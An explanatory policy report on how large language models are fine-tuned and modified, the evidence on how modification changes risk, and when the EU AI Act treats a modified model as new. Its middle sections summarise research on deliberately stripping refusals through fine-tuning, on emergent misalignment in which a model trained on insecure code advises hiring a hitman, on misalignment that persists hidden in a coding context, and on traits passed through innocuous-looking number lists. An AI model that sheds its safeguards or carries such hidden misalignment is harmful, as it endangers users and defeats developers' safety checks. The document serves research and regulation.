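# Regulating the fine-tuning, retraining and deployment of large language models

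## What does it mean to modify a language model, and who does it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It is the most familiar kind of foundation model, which is a model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba keep updating their own models after release, and hospitals, banks, start-ups and hobbyists change models that somebody else built. Such a change can make a model better at reading contracts, but it can also make the model more likely to help with something dangerous. Governments therefore have to decide whether to require anything of the party making the change, such as a notice, a safety test or an application for approval. Much of the disagreement is about what a modification physically is, who can make one, and how many people do.

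### Changing the weights

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them, and they start out random. During pre-training, the first and usually the most expensive stage, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, compares each prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model writes fluently but follows instructions badly and refuses very little, so the developer trains it further to hold a conversation, do as the user asks and turn down some requests. Those learned refusals are among the model's safeguards, and they are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

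Fine-tuning is more of this kind of training, applied to an already trained model and usually with far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier (anyone who changes a model that someone else developed) collects prompts paired with the right replies. A law firm, for example, might collect a few thousand client questions with answers its partners would approve. Training then adjusts the weights until similar replies become likely. In reinforcement learning, which doesn't need example answers, the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or a program that checks whether code runs.

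Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many modifiers train a small add-on instead, usually through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W; the modified model then uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service because it makes training faster and cheaper without much loss of performance. Modifiers can distribute the add-on, or adapter, as a small separate file. This complicates any rule about "models", because the file does nothing by itself, but anyone who has the original model can easily combine the two.

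In distillation, a developer collects a large model's answers and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. Only the smaller model's weights change, and the larger model's owner may never have released its weights. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) places distillation at the top of its scale of customisation, above fine-tuning. One could equally argue that distillation creates a new model from the larger one's answers. Two simpler operations are very common on model-sharing sites. Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and merging blends the weights of two or more models.

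### Changing everything except the weights

The lower levels of Hacker and Holweg's scale cover changes that don't alter the model's weights. A user can write a more careful prompt. A company can change a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. It can also add document retrieval, where software searches the company's own files and pastes the relevant passages into the prompt. Other writers add scaffolding to the list, meaning a program around the model that lets it call tools such as a search engine, feeds the results back, and keeps it working through a long task.

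Changes that leave a model's weights alone can still matter a great deal. In an example from Hacker and Holweg, a maintenance assistant retrieves an obsolete manual because nobody has updated its document store, and the advice endangers a worker, though the model is exactly as its developer shipped it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) count scaffolding as modification alongside fine-tuning, because they are concerned with anything that adds capability or weakens safeguards. A definition that covers only changes to the weights is easier to apply, because the weights either changed or did not, but it leaves out modifiers who add the same capability with ordinary software.

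An AI model is the weights and the code that runs them, while an AI system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and perhaps retrieval and tools. ChatGPT is a system, and OpenAI has swapped the model inside it many times. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. It calls a foundation model of significant generality a "general-purpose AI model", and part of the definition is that others can integrate the model into many different systems. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model has no "intended purpose". The Act's test for a changed high-risk system relies partly on intended purpose, so it is hard to apply to these models.

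According to the same study, there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, just as there is none for the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank. For example, an engineer can rewrite the code so that the same computations run faster on new chips, which is a large change by some measures but doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Someone therefore has to choose the threshold on policy grounds.

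### Measuring the work that goes into training

One way to size a modification is by the arithmetic it took. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the weights. The 6 has a simple origin. As a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes 4 more.

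Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat less than the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A modifier then fine-tunes all of the model's weights on 100 million tokens, a large dataset for most firms. That takes 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guideline, a modifier becomes a provider (the party with the main legal duties) at a third of the original compute. The modifier would need to fine-tune on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

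The formula is rough. LoRA takes closer to 4 operations per parameter per token than 6, because the computer doesn't have to calculate adjustments to the frozen weights. Reinforcement learning can take much more compute than the formula gives, because the model first has to generate all its attempts, including those that training doesn't use. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and for these the parameter count in the formula should include only that fraction.

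### Downloading a model or renting one

Someone who modifies an open-weight model downloads the weights, then changes and runs the model on machines they control. The original developer, who trained the model that others build on, sees neither the new training data nor the result. A licence may forbid some uses, but it does not technically prevent them. If the developer later deletes the download page, people who already have copies can still use them.

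With a fine-tuning service, the company keeps the model's weights. A customer of Microsoft's service prepares a dataset, starts a training job, follows its progress, then deploys and evaluates the tuned model. OpenAI sold reinforcement learning in a similar way. VentureBeat reported that outside developers could use OpenAI's dashboard to make a private version of its o4-mini model and connect it to their own databases. The company running such a service can inspect the data before training, test the tuned model before it goes live, log how people use it, and refuse service.

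The provider can also shut down its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the timetable for ending its self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed the service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped new jobs for those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer can start new jobs. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base model. For tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the shutdown date was 23 October 2026. The developer of an open-weight model has no comparable way to stop people from tuning it or running tuned versions.

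Some arrangements fall in between. According to Tessl, a software vendor, businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's after OpenAI's announcement. Amazon hosts the Claude service but did not train the model. Hugging Face (2026) noted in its spring survey of open models that the American start-up Thinking Machines built its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on open weights. Thinking Machines can see what customers do on Tinker, but the models' original developers cannot.

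### From developer to deployer

Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open-weight models, is also part of the supply chain. Original developers upload weights to it, modifiers download them, and many modifiers upload their changed versions, which others can modify again. The last actor in the chain is the deployer, an organisation such as a hospital that uses an AI system in its work without being its provider. One company can have several of these roles at once.

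Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, which varied widely in size and shape. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. This comparison used the models' descriptions and metadata, so it is weak evidence about their behaviour, but it suggests that people who modify a model separately tend to change it in the same directions.

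Modified copies of a model can also appear quickly. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, last updated eleven days before, and three copies that other people had modified. One was compressed for smaller machines, and the other two were advertised in their names as no longer refusing requests. Of the thirty models on the page, four were advertised this way.

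The people and organisations that modify language models range from individuals to large corporations, as Williams and colleagues observe. By Hugging Face's figures, developers unaffiliated with any company or institution accounted for 17% of all downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Much of their work consists of compressing, adapting and redistributing other people's models. Large firms also adapt other developers' models. Most American open models of more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) about Hugging Face's summer report.

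### How many modified models there are

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 public models in late October 2026, including both originals and modified versions, and image and speech models as well as language models. According to 华尔街见闻, the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or roughly 2,500 a day. Of these models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Hugging Face's spring survey put the share below 200 downloads at only about half, so the exact split is uncertain. A regulator who looked only at the most downloaded 1.5% would still have about 44,000 repositories to review.

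It is hard to say how many of the three million models are modifications of others. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular starting point, and counts of their descendants vary widely. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 across its "ecosystem", according to Rai (2026), *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix about Hugging Face's autumn report, gives over 170,000. The differences probably come from what each party chose to include.

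All such counts depend on uploaders honestly naming the parent model, which is optional on Hugging Face and which nobody verifies. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry from their weights, cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models have no documented parent. The true number of modified models is therefore likely to be well above the declared number.

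There is no good count of how many people modify language models. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, but many of them only download. Models that customers tune on closed services are private, so there is no public list of them to count. The number of modifications also no longer tracks the number of people. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting models, datasets and applications together.

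A law could apply at three points. It could govern the modification itself, by forbidding some changes or placing duties on whoever makes them. This is most practical where a company runs the training as a service, and least practical where an unknown person has the weights on their own computer. It could require notice, so that a modifier, or an original developer who retrains a model already in use, has to tell a regulator or the next party in the chain what changed. Or it could require permission to deploy, so that people could train what they like but would need approval before using the result with patients or customers. A deployer such as a hospital is easy to find, but a modifier who only uploads a file for others to download may never ask for permission.

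## How much can a small modification change a model's risk?

Whether these rules would be worthwhile depends on how much a modification can change what a model does. A modification can make the model better at something dangerous, weaken its safeguards by accident, or be used to remove them deliberately. Researchers have measured all three effects, though some of the best-known studies used models that are now two or three years old.

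### Making a model more capable

It is hard to compare a better score on a mathematics test with a better score on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got around this by converting improvements into training compute. Take a model that a developer trained with compute C, modify it, and record its new score. Then estimate C′, the compute that an unmodified model of the same family would need to reach that score. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain:

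compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that, on that test, the modification was worth as much as training the model with five times the compute.

One of the fourteen cases in Davidson and colleagues' paper is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the fine-tuning improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives some of the paper's other estimates of this kind of gain.

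| Modification | Changes the model's weights? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Yes | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | Yes | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
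| Prompting the model to reason step by step | No | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | No, only the checker's | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took all their scores from other people's papers, could often give only a lower bound, and have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on a mathematics test doesn't make a model 20 times better at anything else. Most of the models date from the GPT-3 era, when developers did far less training after pre-training than they do now, which left more room for others to improve them.

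A newer estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it, on a test of PhD-level science questions. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models and their pre-training compute. A similar comparison between two of Anthropic's Claude models gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. About half of the gain in the Claude comparison came from this training, and the other half from letting the model produce much longer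 answers.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because outsiders have to guess which model the developer started from. The gain was also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI tracks. Still, the gain is large for a stage of training that would fall below the EU's one-third threshold. The original developers did this work themselves, with resources that few modifiers have, so it is better evidence of what retraining can do than of what a start-up can do with someone else's model. Developers have since relied more on retraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training, on a smaller model.

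*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that fine-tuning can help a great deal on narrow tasks but in most cases only "modulates" a model's general capabilities, which is why many people see no need for immediate oversight of it. Davidson and colleagues also found that most gains were confined to particular kinds of task. The risk depends on which task improves. A narrow gain in contract law is harmless, but one in chemistry might not be, and Davidson and colleagues give the example of connecting a model to laboratory robots that synthesise chemicals. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI coding assistants make it easier for people without specialist training to fine-tune biological models.

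### Losing safeguards by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it less safe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether fine-tuning can do so anyway. They fine-tuned two models that normally refuse harmful requests, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful replies. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received a 5.

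One pass of training on the Alpaca dataset raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass on Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on new material may overwrite part of what the model learned in safety training, as happens with other skills, or that training a model to be as helpful as possible may conflict with training it to refuse. When they mixed examples of refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training fell to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%.

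The same paper gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a chatbot to tutor high-school students. The company assumes the original developer has handled safety, and its own data contains nothing harmful, so it has no obvious reason to check.

Later work suggests that the effect is less regular. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families on five harmless datasets, with four training set-ups each. They then tested the models with 1,840 unsafe requests. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. At the end of training, only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, was less safe on average than before. The two largest, with 8 billion each, were about as safe as before, and one Qwen model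 had improved. Qi and colleagues' main results came from a single pass, when the newer study also found a decline, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A modifier therefore can't assume either that harmless training has damaged the safeguards or that it hasn't.

It is hard to measure how much a modification changes a model's risk. Some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions answered everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous information. A reply of "B" to such a request helps nobody, but the automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard, marked many of these replies as unsafe. A second judge, which checked only whether the model had refused, gave different results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Canadian government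 laboratory, found that trivial changes to the set-up could shift the safety scores of fine-tuned models by a surprising amount. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the same modification had made a model less safe.

### Narrow training, broad effects

In the experiments so far, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe harmful answers to harmless questions, an effect they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user complained about their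 husband, for instance, it suggested hiring a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the share rose to about 50%.

In control experiments, Betley and colleagues did not see this change in models they trained on secure code, or in models they trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. So the flawed code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues think the model generalises from the intent that the examples imply, because an assistant that adds flaws to a customer's program without saying so is acting badly. Other researchers have found similar effects from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports,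 with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

These models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a tester who checked only for refusals, as in the experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, would probably have passed them.

Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is the largest replication so far, with more than a million model answers. It confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models it found the effect consistently in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Across all the models, the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, since alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models it covers, two from OpenAI and two very large ones from Qwen. Schreiber and Goldstein also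 point out that the original 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Researchers disagree about whether a modifier can reliably avoid misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that it usually learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through training and concluded that stopping early would not be a reliable fix, because the skill kept improving after the misalignment had begun. Schreiber and Goldstein tested many more models, including the large ones where the effect is strongest, so their evidence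 is better. But stopping early only works if the modifier knows to look for misalignment and tests for it as well as for skill at the task.

Further training may not fully repair a misaligned model. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the same questions came with instructions that set the model up as a coding assistant, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The bad behaviour had become rarer and harder to find, and it appeared in the setting that most resembled the insecure-code training.

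Inspecting the training data has limits too. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write lists of numbers, removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, even though no human reviewer would have seen anything wrong with the lists. This is a laboratory result, but it matters for distillation, which also trains one model on another's outputs.

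*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives regulators reasons to doubt that a single number can capture a model's misalignment. Misalignment rates depend on the judge and on where the tester sets the cut-off, and it can be difficult to tell misalignment from a general loss of ability. Two models with the same overall rate can also behave badly in quite different ways. The paper proposes replacing the single rate with a profile of eight separate behaviours, scored on 3,202 test items.

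### Removing safeguards on purpose

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards has been cheap. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than 20 cents. With open-weight models, nobody can block the fine-tuning, and versions already modified to stop refusing harmful requests are easy to download from Hugging Face.

Developers releasing a model's weights usually report how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker would modify it first. OpenAI therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and perhaps several million dollars'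 worth of computing, who could not train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. They first produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and compared it with other models, including OpenAI's closed o3.

The further training made a clear difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the human expert baseline. Much of the improvement came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser better. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. The two models scored about the same on tests by the non-profit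 SecureBio.

The training barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, and that it failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, weaknesses that OpenAI had already spent a lot of training on. This supports the view that fine-tuning adds less to a model that its developer has already trained extensively.

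OpenAI calls its threshold for serious concern "High". In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below it. The company's internal safety group concluded that the modified gpt-oss didn't reach it either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

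The exercise was much more informative than a refusal rate, but it had weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues list. The training data was small and had gaps, the software around the model was simple, and a more patient attacker might get further. They did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. OpenAI also designed and ran the test, and decided what the result meant for its own product.

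The cybersecurity finding also quickly became outdated. *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, an article in the trade publication TechInformed, covers tests of a much larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has since released the weights. The agencies that ran the tests found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, so an attacker would hardly need to modify it. The simulations differ from OpenAI's, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but it is no longer safe to assume, as it was in August 2025, that no open model can complete such an attack.

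Worst-case testing has since gained support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats it as necessary before any open-weight release, on the grounds that ordinary tests show only the least a model could do if misused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that developers need to assess the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is still unclear how to do so rigorously.

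### How much harm has there been?

This evidence all comes from the laboratory. When Williams and colleagues looked for cases in which a modified model had caused real-world harm, they found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce". One reason they give is that it is hard to prove that a harm resulted from the modification and would not have happened with the original model. Another is that journalists tend to write about the AI product and its misuse without asking which model it used or whether anyone had modified it. Poor records of which models descend from which probably also make such cases harder to identify.

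Sexual deepfakes are the most likely exception. People have modified image generators such as Stable Diffusion to produce more realistic fake pictures of real people, and British television has reported on hundreds of celebrities who appear in deepfake pornography. Williams and colleagues could not establish that the people who made those images had used modified models, though they consider it plausible for at least some. The victims are harmed either way, but the evidence does not link that harm to a specific change in a specific model, and a law on modification would need that link. A rule written for large language models, or one that applies only above a high compute threshold, also might not cover these image generators.

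Evidence of harm may be scarce because there is little harm, or because nobody is in a position to see it. Sceptics have a better argument than the lack of cases. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the risk people already face from closed models and older technology such as web search. A model adds little risk if it gives dangerous instructions that a search engine already provides. They found the evidence for marginal risk weak for several kinds of misuse, and called for more studies.

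This argument implies that once someone has uploaded a version of a model that refuses nothing, the next hundred such versions add almost no risk, because anyone who wants one can already get it. Nearly all of the added risk comes from the first version, or arguably from the release of the original weights. If regulators put the same duties on every modifier, they would spend most of their effort on versions that add almost no risk.

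The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) describes broad agreement on using marginal risk as the yardstick, but it also gives the main objection. If each release can be slightly riskier than what is already available, a series of small steps can lead to a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. For example, if every new release adds 5% to the risk, fifteen releases more than double it (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1), yet each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk. The report proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first and measuring each addition against that. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own release.

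The strongest experimental support for the sceptics comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Language models had been outscoring experts on written tests about laboratory protocols, and Hong and colleagues tested whether this would help beginners do laboratory work. They ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and registered the analysis before seeing the results. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. Presumably much of what the novices lacked was manual skill, which is hard to learn from a chatbot.

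This result should make people more careful about inferring danger from benchmark scores, including those in OpenAI's worst-case tests. But a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. The participants were beginners, so the trial doesn't show how much a model could help a trained biologist. It also didn't test modified models, and the models it used dated from mid-2025. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, so by late 2026 anyone can probably download and modify a stronger model than the participants used. Only another trial could show whether that changes the outcome.

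### What this means for regulation

The risk of a modification doesn't track its size. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, about the scale of the insecure-code experiment, takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP

or one five-millionth of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold. Now suppose that a publisher trains the same model on 500 billion tokens of Indonesian novels and newspapers. That takes over 160,000 times as much compute as the insecure code, and the result may be no more dangerous than the original.

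The starting model is probably a better guide to risk. Emergent misalignment appears mainly in large models, and removing a weak model's refusals gives an attacker little of value. The purpose of the training also matters, though a regulator can't always infer it from the data, as the number lists show. For open-weight models, timing matters too, because a test can prevent a dangerous release only if it is done before the weights are published. Davidson and colleagues suggest leaving a safety buffer by starting protective measures below the capability level that looks dangerous today, to allow for improvements that others will make later.

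The most direct approach is to test the modified model, whatever the size of the change. That would catch many of the problems described here, including some the modifier didn't know about. But a legal pass mark would have to specify the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the settings. The choice of questions can change the result: after the same training, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on one list of questions and 6% on another.

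## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

Whether EU law treats a modified model as new depends mainly on how much compute the modification used, and involves no test of the modified model. Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, chose this threshold in July 2025 because the Act does not set one.

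### What the Act leaves open

The AI Act's articles are binding. Courts use its recitals, the numbered explanations at the front, to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. According to recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Under recital 109, a provider's duties after a modification "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". For example, the provider might add a description of the changes and the new training data to the existing documentation.

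No article of the AI Act specifies how much a model must change before it counts as a new one, or who is then responsible for it, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Article 25 covers companies that change somebody else's product, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

Hacker and Holweg describe two ways to read the Act's treatment of modified general-purpose models. On the narrow reading, the Act places no duties on people who modify these models, and recital 109 only saves work for an original developer who updates its own model. On the broad reading, anyone who modifies such a model may become a provider, with duties that cover only the change. They accept that a court could adopt either reading but think the case for the broad one is much stronger.

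They give three reasons for rejecting the narrow reading. First, the original developer often doesn't know that someone has fine-tuned its model, so it makes no sense to give that developer the duties. Second, Recital 109 refers to "value chain obligations", a phrase that would be pointless if a single company did everything. Third, the narrow reading would leave nobody responsible for dangerous modifications. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech from a forum such as 4chan and releases the result as a chatbot. On the narrow reading, nobody would have to assess the chatbot's risks, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and a chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the duties of high-risk deployers don't apply.

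The chatbot example is a good reason to want such a rule, but weaker evidence that the Act contains one. Lawmakers wrote Article 25 for high-risk systems only, and Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that this suggests an intention to focus the duties for general-purpose models on original developers. The Act's definition of a provider supports the broad reading more directly. Under Article 3(3), a provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name. If fine-tuning can produce a new model, as stated in recital 97, then whoever did the fine-tuning has developed a model and fits the definition. This leaves open how much fine-tuning is needed to produce a new model.

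### Six ways to become a provider

A company that only uses AI can become a provider in several ways, sometimes without noticing. Hacker and Holweg count six.

| What the company does | What it becomes the provider of | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a general-purpose model into an AI system | The system | Article 3(68) |
| Puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system | The high-risk system | Article 25(1)(a) |
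| Puts its name or trademark on a general-purpose model | The model | Article 25(1)(a), by analogy |
| Starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose | The system, now high-risk | Article 25(1)(c) |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The modified system | Article 25(1)(b) |
| Modifies a general-purpose model | The modified model | Article 25(1), by analogy, with recital 109 |

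Building a model into a system has the mildest consequences. The company becomes the provider of a system, so the duties for model providers don't apply to it. Unless the system is high-risk, the company's main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with AI. A change of purpose is easier to overlook. Hacker and Holweg argue that if a personnel department uses ChatGPT to assess a few job candidates, the company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks every result.

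Their rule on naming a model is more doubtful. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company would become a model provider if it offered its staff a model called "PromptCompany-GPT", because the name suggests that the firm helped develop the model. It could avoid this by choosing "UnicornGPT" instead. A duty that a company can escape by choosing a different name would do little for safety. The Commission's examples of model providers also include no company that merely renames a model.

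The duties attached to high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Once the duties apply, someone else's modification that makes a system high-risk may also affect the provider of the original system, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank. Whether a change to a high-risk system is "substantial" depends on its effect on the system's compliance or intended purpose, not on how much compute it used.

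### The Commission's test for models

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the broad reading but apply it to very few modifiers. A modifier becomes a provider only if several conditions are met.

The modifier has to be independent of the original provider. If the provider hires a contractor to do more training, the result is still the provider's own model. Fine-tuning services are harder to classify. According to a footnote, one important factor is who controls the weights. A customer who sends a dataset to OpenAI and never holds the weights may therefore not count as a modifier, however much the data changes the model.

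The original also has to be a general-purpose model. The Commission's indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, regardless of its training compute.

The modifier must then place the changed model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public repository, selling access to it or building it into an app can all count, even if the modifier is based outside the EU. Some internal use also counts, so a bank that never sells its fine-tuned model could still be covered if it uses the model in decisions that affect people's rights.

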